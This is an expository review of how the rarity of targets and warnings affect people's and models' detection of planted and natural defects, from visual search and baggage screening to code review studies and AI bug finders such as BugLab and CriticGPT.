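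Feedback explains part of the difference. Caruso and colleagues recount that in later studies of single-item judgements, people's concept of the target widened when they got no feedback, but they adopted the usual stricter criterion when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Someone who keeps answering "no" may start to doubt their idea of the target unless feedback keeps confirming that "no" was correct. Across the visual search studies in the meta-analysis, feedback after every display increased the shift towards strictness by about one standard deviation.

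Feedback can't be the whole explanation, since Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw misses triple when targets were rare. In several recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed people's bias against reporting a target but did not reliably produce the opposite bias. People seem to broaden their idea of what counts as a target mainly when the category is vague and they judge one item at a time.

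Code review includes both judgements with a definite answer, such as whether a loop runs once too often, and judgements without one, such as whether a function is too complicated. If Levari's result carries over to code review, a team whose serious defects have become rare might start to treat lesser problems as serious while its reviewers miss more of the rare definite errors. This would be hard to notice because the number of review comments might not fall.

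### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airports use a modern version of the radar technique that Weinberg borrowed for planting errors in programs. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener spots it, the machine immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system raises the prevalence of threats, gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and measures each screener's hit rate. At many airports, European rules require screeners whose hit rate is too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

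Screeners have a high hit rate on projected threats, about 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. It is less clear how well they detect real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* quotes miss rates for baggage screeners of up to 95%. The two figures come from different places and different kinds of test, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of using artificial threats, but it is too large to assume that screeners catch 88% of real threats.

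It is hard to tell whether projection helps screeners find real threats or mainly projected ones, because real threats are too rare to measure what fraction of them screeners catch. According to Becker and colleagues, one study found that threat detection rose in airports that adopted projection compared with airports that did not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers can't check how well it works now.

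In the first laboratory experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. In one version of the task, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the ordinary ones and pointed out the target after each answer. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed near 2% or below. Putting the extra displays in a single block, where half had no target, helped about as much.

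The next experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O. Recall on a target tended to improve more when the planted displays contained it more often. When every planted display contained the same target, recall on the other did not improve.

The eye-tracking experiment suggests why. The planted displays raised recall from 68% to 76%, but observers inspected about as many shapes before answering "no" (16.8 on average, against 16.5 without planting). Their first dozen or so glances went disproportionately to shapes that resembled the target planted most often. They had learned to look at those shapes first, which helped only with targets that looked like the planted ones. In a final experiment without feedback, recall on the frequently planted target still improved. Becker and colleagues infer that planting works mostly by making people expect that target more often.

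Letters are an extreme case because a T and an O share no features. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a burst of displays, some containing guns and knives, improved detection of other guns and knives. Becker and colleagues conjecture that planting a varied set of weapons might make people better at finding weapons in general. A cautious prediction for code is that planting off-by-one errors in pull requests would make reviewers better at finding off-by-one errors but would do little to help them find other defects.

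Planting also depends on screeners not recognising the plants. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats projected into a bag and 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners who recognise such images can score well without searching well, and may start to look for the flaws instead of the threats. CREST, a British security research centre, doubts in its guide *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets* that projected images can yet look real enough to change how common screeners believe threats are. Planted bugs with a recognisable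 style have the same weakness.

Most other remedies have done worse. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at eliminated the effect. Of seven changes Wolfe's group tried, only the bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Results for having two people search are mixed. In a breast screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen, so a team that can have a second reader may gain nothing by planting known cases instead.

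The effect disappeared completely when experimenters asked observers which object looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. Observers could no longer answer "no", so every display without a target produced a false alarm. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which observers said whether the chosen object really was a target. Someone who must name the five most suspicious places in every pull request is in much the same position as the first observers. The list may well include a rare defect, but somebody still has to decide which entries are real defects.

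### From pictures to email and code

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, studied the question in a reading task. Participants did simulated office work with email and had to catch occasional attacks, which they were more likely to miss when attacks were rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a prevalence paradox, because a better filter lets fewer attacks through but makes people worse at catching the ones that remain. Automatic tests and checkers filter defects in software, and the same trade-off could arise there. The filter may still be well worth having. If it removes nine attacks in ten, more attacks would get through overall only if people's miss rate rose more than tenfold.

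Programmers already borrow ideas from this research. The essay *What Is Code Review For?* argues that fatigue and lapses of attention make people unreliable at catching bugs by reading, so teams should leave the job to automatic tools. But it doesn't measure how the prevalence of bugs affects reviewers, and the experiments with pictures can't supply those measurements because code review differs in several important ways.

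The lack of a time limit in code review may matter little, since Fleck and Mitroff also let people search for as long as they liked, and the meta-analysis found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the shift. Pace may matter more, because an observer sees a thousand displays in an hour and soon learns how rare targets are, whereas a code reviewer might need months to see as many changes. Reviewers may instead base their expectations on what they know about the author or the project, or on a warning that a defect is present.

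Code also contains many types of defect, and people adjust to the frequency of each type separately. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because some rare items may have been harder to see for other reasons. Still, a reviewer who finds something to criticise in most pull requests could be doing a high-prevalence search for untidy code and a very low-prevalence search for security flaws in the same lines.

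The comparison between visual search and code review is weakest where reviewers must read for meaning. An observer who looks at the right place has a fair chance of recognising a gun by its shape. A reviewer can read every line of a change and still miss a fault in how two distant functions interact, or a missing check. Learning what a target looks like would help reviewers find a call to a notoriously unsafe function, but it would help little with the wrong or oversimplified algorithms that made up most of the faults Just and colleagues could not imitate with mutants.

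Most of these experiments also require an answer for every display. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) used a search with no separate displays, in which observers responded only when they thought they saw a target, and found no effect of target frequency on false alarms. A pull request resembles a single display because the reviewer must decide whether to approve it. An audit of a whole program is closer to the continuous search, so rarity might affect an auditor's criterion less.

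Code reviewers hear about their false alarms sooner than their misses. A code author who disagrees with a comment usually replies within hours or days. A missed defect may surface months later, often without anyone tracing it back to the reviewer, or it may never surface. In laboratory searches, false feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report targets more readily. If feedback that understates misses has the opposite effect, ordinary code review makes reviewers less willing to report defects, even before rarity has any effect.

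## Developers reviewing code with and without a warning

To study prevalence in code review the way psychologists study it with pictures, a researcher would need each programmer to review hundreds of changes. It is much easier to give many programmers one change that contains a defect and vary what they are told about the defect. These experiments can't show how reviewers adapt when defects are rare, but they show how much recall depends on a hint.

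Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested the effect of a very weak hint, that a defect exists. They recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. They told participants that the research was about improving code review and did not mention security.

Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The researchers wrote the code themselves, so that nobody would already know it, and planted two defects. One was an ordinary bug, a corner case that the code handled wrongly. The other was a vulnerability, and chance decided which of two types a participant got:

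- For 80 people, the program inserted an employee's ID into a database query exactly as the user had typed it. This allows SQL injection, in which a user types something that changes what the query does.
- For the other 66, the program did not check how many days of holiday an employee asked to buy. Someone who asked for a negative number would receive money instead of paying it.

Both vulnerabilities come from trusting what a user types, and a reviewer could spot either one from the change alone. However, the unchecked quantity doesn't follow a pattern as well known as SQL injection, which is a textbook example.

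After the review, participants answered questions about their security knowledge. The researchers then told them that the change contained a vulnerability, without giving its type or location, and asked them to look again unless they thought they had already found it.

| Planted vulnerability | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 (46%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |
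| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 (13%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

These percentages are calculated from the counts in the article's tables, which give 21% for the unchecked quantity in the first review and 32% for both reviews together. The article's text instead reports 18% and 40%.

The type of vulnerability mattered more than the warning. Reviewers found the SQL injection without a warning about twice as often as they found the unchecked quantity with a warning and a second attempt. A tester who planted only SQL injections would have concluded that four in five programmers can find an input flaw once they know it is there, while one who planted only unchecked quantities would have concluded that one in three can.

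Participants who found the SQL injection on the second attempt most often said they had needed a reminder to think about security (13 mentions; some participants gave more than one reason). One wrote, "At first I was looking mainly for good programming practices." Another reason, with three mentions, was that they had noticed the flaw the first time but weren't confident it was a problem. These two reasons roughly match the two kinds of miss that eye tracking revealed in visual search.

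The warning could do little for people who lacked the relevant knowledge. "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability," wrote one person who never found the SQL injection. In eight explanations, people who never found the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Knowing that a defect exists gives reviewers a point at which to stop searching, and these reviewers thought they had reached it.

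### The warning or the second look

Everyone who reviewed the code a second time had been warned first. Some people would probably have found the flaw just by rereading the 140 lines. The questions about security came before the warning and may have been enough of a reminder by themselves.

Braz and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of the warning, but their test can't separate that effect from the effect of reading the code a second time. They used McNemar's test, which takes people measured twice and compares how many changed in each direction. Twenty people went from missing the vulnerability to finding it. Nobody could change in the other direction, because the researchers counted second-review results only for people who had missed it in the first. The test therefore compared 20 with a number that had to be zero, and it would have given the same result if all 20 had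 succeeded only because they read the code twice.

In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants found the ordinary bug. Finding the bug and finding the vulnerability were not noticeably related, so roughly 38 of the 80 people who missed the vulnerability had probably missed the bug too. None of them reported the bug on the second look, which is weak evidence that rereading the code is not enough to expose many of the remaining defects.

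But they had just heard that the study was about security and that the code contained a vulnerability. They may have paid no attention to ordinary bugs, or noticed this one and not bothered to write it down. The result is therefore weak evidence that the warning did more than the second look. It also suggests that a warning about one kind of defect can stop people from looking for other kinds. Asking half of the people who missed the vulnerability to look again without a warning would have separated the effect of the warning from that of the second look.

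### Asking for a security review

The next experiment avoided this problem by giving each participant a single review. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, randomly assigned 150 participants to four sets of instructions. One group had no special instructions. The researchers told a second group about their interest in security issues and defined a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist.

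Unlike the earlier warning, the request did not say that the code contained a vulnerability, though participants may well have guessed that it did.

The change, 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service, contained two planted vulnerabilities. When a database operation failed, the program wrote the whole query, including the user's sensitive details, to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method with well-known weaknesses. Before the experiment, two security engineers tried the review. They read the code before the checklist, and each found both flaws.

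| Instructions | Found the leak into the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The request has a large effect. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for review time, so extra time is unlikely to fully explain it.

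Braz and colleagues say that a request makes reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. The share of people who found at least one vulnerability was 24% (8 of 33) among those without special instructions and 72% (84 of 117) in the other groups, which is three times as high. Odds are the number of people who succeeded divided by the number who did not, so the odds were 8/25, or 0.32, in the first group and 84/33, or about 2.5, in the others, which is roughly eight times as high. The 2021 article's claim that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the unchecked quantity is also based on an odds ratio, and those shares also differ by a factor of three.

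Some reviewers in the group without instructions missed flaws because they did not consider security part of their job. When asked why they had missed the leak, people most often said they had focused on something other than security. Three said that finding the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment. Such reviewers might have recognised the flaw if they had been asked to look for it.

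Developers' answers about what they look for in a review also depend on whether the question mentions security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom said they worked on software where security matters. Only 9 respondents mentioned security when the researchers asked what they focus on in a review. After the researchers brought it up, 111 respondents said they always consider it.

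Reviewers on some projects probably need less reminding. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, an encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. They found that reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 types of coding weakness. This figure shows how varied the concerns were, but not how many weaknesses of each type the reviewers missed.

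### Why the checklists added so little

Braz and colleagues adapted the longer checklist from one published by OWASP, an organisation that promotes secure web software. They cut its 78 items to 22, some of which did not apply to the code, and turned them into questions that participants could tick off. The shorter checklist had only the seven items relevant to this change. Both lists included questions that pointed to the two planted vulnerabilities, so they gave participants much more specific hints than the request alone.

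Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. Of the developers given the short list, 68% found the MD5 problem, compared with 61% of those given only the request. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −13 to 28.

The participants' comments suggest why a more specific hint might fail. One person with a checklist considered the use of MD5 and decided it was a good choice. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer still has to know what is wrong with it. Others said they found the flaw before looking at the checklist, and a few ignored it or read it only after finishing the review. Even so, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist considered it helpful.

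### What happened to false alarms

Asking reviewers to focus on security could raise recall by making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or by making them more willing to report a defect on weak evidence, which would also produce more false alarms.

Braz and colleagues sorted participants' comments by whether each one identified a planted vulnerability, but did not report how many false alarms participants raised. They could have counted most other reports of vulnerabilities as false alarms, because they had used pilot runs to check that the code contained no other problems.

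The missing number matters a lot for ordinary review. Suppose that reviewers without a security request find 21% of vulnerabilities, as they did with MD5, and wrongly report one in 2% of sound changes. If one change in a hundred contains a vulnerability, about 10% of their reports are right. A request then raises recall to 61%. Here is what happens to precision under the two explanations, using the standard signal detection model:

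| What the request changes | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no request) | 21% | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, with no extra false alarms | 61% | 2% | 24% |
| Criterion only | 61% | 16% | 4% |

With the same gain in recall, the share of reports that are correct could more than double or fall by more than half. The actual effect may be somewhere in between, but the researchers can't determine it from a single change that contains two vulnerabilities. They would also have needed to give some participants a change without defects.

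An earlier experiment, published in 2013, did look at false reports. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types, including SQL injection. None of the developers found all seven, although security was the whole task. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This could be because some developers had a looser criterion for reporting a vulnerability, or because some put in more effort and reported more of both. Either way, ranking these developers by recall alone would have favoured some of the people who raised the most false alarms.

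### When another reviewer has already found a bug

In daily work, reviewers often get unintended hints because they can read earlier reviewers' comments. A comment about one bug is a fairly specific hint, since it gives the bug's type and an example. It might help reviewers find more bugs of that type, or it might distract them from everything else.

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports an experiment with 85 developers. Each developer reviewed one of two Java changes, each containing three planted bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The others saw no comments. The researchers asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible in as little time as possible and to ignore style and design.

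In one change, the comment was about a missing check for null, the value that Java uses for "no object". A function that expects an object can crash if it receives null. According to Spadini and colleagues, reviewers seldom check a function's inputs for null because they expect the calling code to have done so. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, which reviewers normally look for.

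| Type of bug in the comment | Found the other bug of that type, with comment | Without comment | Found the bug of a different type, with comment | Without comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the fivefold improvement on null checks was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that a comment works as a reminder, helping when it mentions something reviewers would otherwise not consider and adding little when they are already looking for it. This is plausible, and it fits the request to focus on security, which also helped with something many reviewers had left out. It also resembles the visual search result in which planted displays improved recall only on the target they contained. However, the conclusion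 rests on one example of each type of bug, in two different pieces of code.

The study's other conclusion, that comments do not distract reviewers from different bugs, has weaker support. In both code changes, people who saw a comment found the bug of a different type slightly less often. The drop was 16 percentage points for the change with the null checks. With only 38 people, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 40 points to a gain of about 10.

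If a team planted missing null checks in its pull requests and told reviewers about each one afterwards, this would probably also remind them to look for missing null checks, so their score on the planted defects would overstate how well they find other kinds.

### Defects that reviewers caught and missed in Chromium OS

All these experiments used short, self-contained code with at least one defect in every change. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied natural defects in Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system that requires a review of every change. They collected 404,878 review requests from 2011 to 2019 and looked for two groups of reviews.

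The first group was 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect. Paul and colleagues searched the comments for 105 words such as "overflow", "race" and "unsafe", then read the promising ones along with the code. They counted a defect only if the developer who wrote the change had acknowledged it or made the recommended fix. For the second group, they took 239 security defects that developers had later fixed and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them. This gave 374 reviews in which reviewers had missed a defect.

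Together, the two groups make up about one in 450 of the review requests. The true prevalence must be higher, since the keyword search will have missed some defects and others remain undiscovered. But even ten times this rate would be far below that of an experiment in which every change is vulnerable.

It is tempting to conclude that reviewers caught 516 of 890 security defects, or 58%, but that is not an estimate of recall. This is a case-control study, a design borrowed from medicine, in which researchers choose two groups by their outcome and then look for differences between them. The sizes of the groups depend on how hard the researchers looked for each. The proportions within the groups are more informative:

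| Type of defect | Caught in review | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronisation (parts of a program that run at the same time and interfere) | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

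Paul and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function or a miscalculated buffer size from a few lines, but may have to follow a resource through a lot of code to notice that the program uses it after releasing it. Some input flaws become apparent only when the program runs.

The search method probably exaggerates the contrast. The keywords included "race", "deadlock" and the names of several dangerous functions, so the search was good at finding comments about those defects. It would have missed a comment such as "shouldn't you check this value first?", which contains none of the keywords. A dangerous function that reviewers missed also counts as an escaped defect only if somebody later reported a security problem with it. Even so, it would take a very large bias to produce 9 caught and 72 escaped for one type and 71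 caught and 4 escaped for another.

Braz and colleagues studied input validation flaws in 2021, and two-thirds of their participants found the planted SQL injection without any warning. But among the naturally occurring input validation flaws in Chromium OS, reviewers missed eight for every one they caught. Only the first figure is a recall rate, so the gap between the two has no exact meaning. One likely reason for the gap is that the planted flaw was a well-known type and participants could see the whole problem in a short change. In an operating system, the input may arrive through files outside the change. The number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor in Paul and colleagues' statistical model, and reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories.

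Surprisingly, the model also showed that reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers might be tired, spend less time on each review, or lack special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The project may also give its most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. In the 2021 experiment, where everybody had an equally difficult change, more frequent reviewers did better.

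Reviewers in Chromium OS sometimes get something like a warning. When a change fixed an earlier bug, the odds that they caught a security defect in it were 4.55 times as high as for other changes. Paul and colleagues think that reviewers are more cautious with bug fixes, and suggest that a tool could label other risky changes "security critical" to make reviewers equally cautious with them. Such a label may well work, but it would differ from the warning in the experiment, which was always true. If a tool labelled one change in five and its labels covered all 890 vulnerable changes in the study, only about one labelled change in 90 would contain one of those defects. Reviewers would soon learn that the label is usually wrong.

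## Bug finders trained on planted bugs, from small classifiers to CriticGPT

People who searched for planted letters got better at finding those letters and no better at finding others. AI systems trained on planted bugs could likewise improve only at finding the kinds of bugs they were trained on. Developers rarely have enough natural bugs to train these systems. A model may need a hundred thousand examples, and collections of natural bugs usually hold a few hundred or a few thousand. A program can plant a bug in any code and supply the right answer at the same time.

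### One model plants bugs and another finds them

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduced BugLab, which trains two models against each other. The selector takes a Python function and either leaves it alone or makes one small change, such as using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, replacing an operator or changing a simple value (0 to 1, for example). The detector has to locate the bug and undo it, or predict that there is none. The selector then trains on the changes that the detector handled worst, so the planted bugs should gradually become harder.

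The best detector correctly located and repaired 70% of randomly planted bugs, but 26% of 2,374 natural bugs of the same kinds, which developers had fixed in published Python packages. Most of the drop came from failing to locate the bugs. The detector located 81% of the planted bugs and 34% of the natural ones, but when given the location, it chose the right repair for 85% and 72%. The gap was widest for wrong assignment operators, where it located 96% of the planted bugs and 20% of the natural ones. Planted bugs may be easier to find because they can land anywhere and probably often look out of place, while natural bugs are slips that developers made and didn't notice.

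Training on the selector's bugs instead of random ones raised the score on natural bugs from 21% to 24%. It made almost no difference on random planted bugs (69.4% and 69.6%), so testing on those alone would not have shown the improvement.

The detector was much worse at recognizing correct code. When Allamanis and colleagues ran it on the functions with natural bugs after developers had fixed them, it still reported a bug in about two-thirds of the functions. They also ran it on popular packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings by hand. Only 19 were real bugs. Most of the false alarms concerned simple values, such as how many times a program retries a connection, where another number would also work. Wrong values made up 12% of the selector's planted bugs but only 4% of the natural ones. They concluded that the selector produced bugs that were "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic".

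### Separating realism from rarity

The warnings could have been so poor because natural bugs differ from planted ones or because they are much rarer. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, changed one condition at a time and found that the difference in bugs mostly lowered recall, while their rarity mostly lowered precision. They trained a classifier on functions half of which contained a planted wrong-variable bug, and it was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test set with natural ones, recall dropped by 56% and precision by only 7%. They then added a large amount of correct code, making bugs rarer, and precision fell to 3%.

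In practice, the share of warnings that are correct would probably be even lower than 3%. The final test set had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 sound ones, or about one in 180, while He and colleagues cite an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. Their counts imply that a detector trained only on planted bugs raised a false alarm on about 5% of sound functions. If only one function in 2,000 were buggy, roughly one warning in 300 would be correct.

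Their remedy was to train in two stages. The first used about 150,000 functions, each with and without a planted bug. The second used a few hundred natural bugs among tens of thousands of sound functions or more. They also tried each ingredient separately:

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in half of the functions | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
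| The same, then planted bugs at realistic rarity | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Natural bugs at realistic rarity, with no first stage | no warnings | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Planted bugs, then natural bugs at realistic rarity | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

The second row shows the effect of rarity alone. The detector became much more reluctant to report anything, as people do when targets are rare, and missed most bugs. With natural bugs in the second stage, it found more bugs and a larger share of its warnings were right. Average precision, a score that covers all possible thresholds, was three to four times as high as after training on planted bugs alone, so the detector gained sensitivity as well as a stricter criterion. Training on planted bugs still helped, because without it the detector for wrong variables never learned to report a bug.

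The two-stage method did not make every detector useful. When He and colleagues applied it to BugLab, precision on wrong operators rose from 3% to 52% and recall fell from 56% to 32%, a tradeoff most developers would accept. On wrong variables precision rose to 67%, but the detector raised only three warnings in the whole test set, two of them correct.

They then scanned current open-source code with their own detectors and read 100 warnings of each type. For wrong variables, 50 were bugs and 10 were code-quality issues, such as unused variables. For wrong operators, 6 were bugs and 80 were code-quality issues, mostly unconventional ways of comparing values. The detector had learned to report these because developers had "fixed" similar code in the training examples. For swapped arguments, 80 were false alarms. These results are still far better than 19 in 1,000, but the method works only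 for types of bug for which somebody has already collected hundreds of examples.

### Vulnerability classifiers and their labels

Classifiers for security flaws mostly learned from natural defects, but many of their training labels were wrong. Researchers had collected code changes that fixed a vulnerability and labelled every function the change touched as vulnerable, even though developers often edit functions that were not vulnerable in the same change.

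Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people judge samples of functions labelled vulnerable in several datasets, and took figures for other datasets from an earlier check. Only 25% of the labels were right in the popular dataset BigVul, and 24% in another, CodeXGLUE. In some datasets, up to 19% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were also in the training set.

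The replacement dataset, PrimeVul, labels a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the repair changed, or if the public record of the vulnerability points to it. In samples checked by hand, 86% to 92% of these labels were right. PrimeVul also excludes duplicates and uses older code for training and newer code for testing.

StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul (F1 is high only if precision and recall both are). The same classifier scored 3% on PrimeVul, and 18% after retraining on PrimeVul's own data. Rarity could explain part of the fall, since PrimeVul's stricter labels leave fewer vulnerable functions, which lowers precision and therefore F1. Ding and colleagues also measured the share of vulnerabilities each classifier missed when its threshold allowed false alarms on at most 0.5% of sound functions, a measure that doesn't depend on how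 common vulnerabilities are. StarCoder2 missed 69% on BigVul and 90% on PrimeVul, even with retraining. Its accuracy on PrimeVul was 97.0%, slightly below the 97.3% that a program would get by calling every function safe.

PrimeVul also includes a paired test, in which a model sees a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately and must flag the first and clear the second. GPT-4 got 13% of the pairs right, compared with 23% for random guessing. It scored lower because it gave both versions the same answer in nearly four out of five pairs, and so got those pairs wrong, while random guessing gives different answers more often. When GPT-4's answers did differ, they were correct about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

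Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, repeated the paired test with newer models. On their largest set of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got 18% right and GPT-5.2 got 11%. When they gave different answers for the two versions in a pair, Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 85%. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Its F1 of 0.67 was the highest of the seven models, but a program that flags every function would get the same score.

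The task itself may be part of the problem. Ding and colleagues suspected that judging whether a function is vulnerable from its code alone "may be asking an impossible question", since its safety can depend on what the rest of the program has already checked. Agents have since replaced these classifiers, and they can open other files, run the program and test a suspicion before reporting it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, concludes that agents have found and confirmed vulnerabilities in real software without human help. The 2026 scores on isolated functions are therefore a poor guide to what the same generation of models can do with a whole program.

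### Inserting bugs that a critic sometimes misses

CriticGPT came between the classifiers and the agents, and it wrote its findings in prose. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so a rater who overlooks a bug teaches the model that buggy code is good. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to critique such answers. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then attaches comments to quoted lines of the code.

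Most of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering, in which a contractor added a subtle bug to the code in a ChatGPT answer and then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and was supposed to submit the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. In BugLab, a model called the selector did a similar job.

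This is a fairly weak filter. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time would still pass 27% of the time, and one it catches half the time would pass 88% of the time. The researchers also didn't enforce the rule strictly. It mostly removed bugs that the critic always found, but they report that it made the inserted bugs noticeably subtler for both themselves and the critics.

The same contractor then ranked three AI-written critiques along with their own description. McAleese and colleagues used such rankings to train a second model to predict which critiques people would prefer, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

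OpenAI tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs held out of training and on natural errors. The natural errors were ChatGPT mistakes that a rater had noticed during ordinary work, when the rater gave the answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

### Natural errors that somebody had already caught

The inserted bugs were harder to find here than the natural errors, although planted bugs are often easier, as they were for BugLab's detector. Contractors reviewing the code without AI help were less likely to write a comprehensive critique, one that left out no clear and severe problem, when the bugs were inserted.

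The natural errors were easier because somebody had already caught them. This is the other side of the earlier example of testing in rounds, where each round finds 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. Here two raters of equal ability do the searching:

| Set of errors | Easy | Hard | Share the second rater finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Errors the first rater caught | 40 | 10 | 68% |
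| Errors the first rater missed | 10 | 40 | 32% |

A test set of caught errors corresponds to the second row, but a critic is most useful for the errors in the third row. The natural bugs in the fuzzing experiments were at the opposite extreme because they had survived years of automatic searching. Whether natural bugs are easier or harder to find than planted ones therefore depends a lot on how the natural bugs were selected.

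The inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the errors ChatGPT makes by itself. McAleese and colleagues don't explain why, but contractors may have avoided trivial bugs, while many of ChatGPT's own errors are small. Most planted bugs don't combine severity with difficulty, and the combination is useful because a critic should be tested on bugs that matter. Still, the inserted bugs are not a sample of the errors that raters miss, and may differ in kind even if they are about as hard to find.

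### The comparison with people

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code, look things up and decline a task. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people caught fewer bugs than the models. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They add that one could surely find people who would beat the models. If people did worse mainly because they commented less, much of the gap reflects their effort or their threshold for reporting a suspicion rather than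 their ability to recognise a bug, and a contractor told to list five suspicions per answer might have caught more.

Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. Some of that difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the errors. A person had already caught every natural error in the set, which favours people. Each inserted bug had been missed at least once by some critic, which should also favour people, but CriticGPT had trained on thousands of critiques of bugs inserted by the same pool of contractors, so it had far more practice with bugs of that kind.

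CriticGPT might have learned only to recognise tampering, as airport screeners can learn to recognise a badly projected image of a gun. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models could barely do it, and larger ones did better. On the code samples where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have relied only on the traces that model used.

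### More bugs caught, more bugs invented

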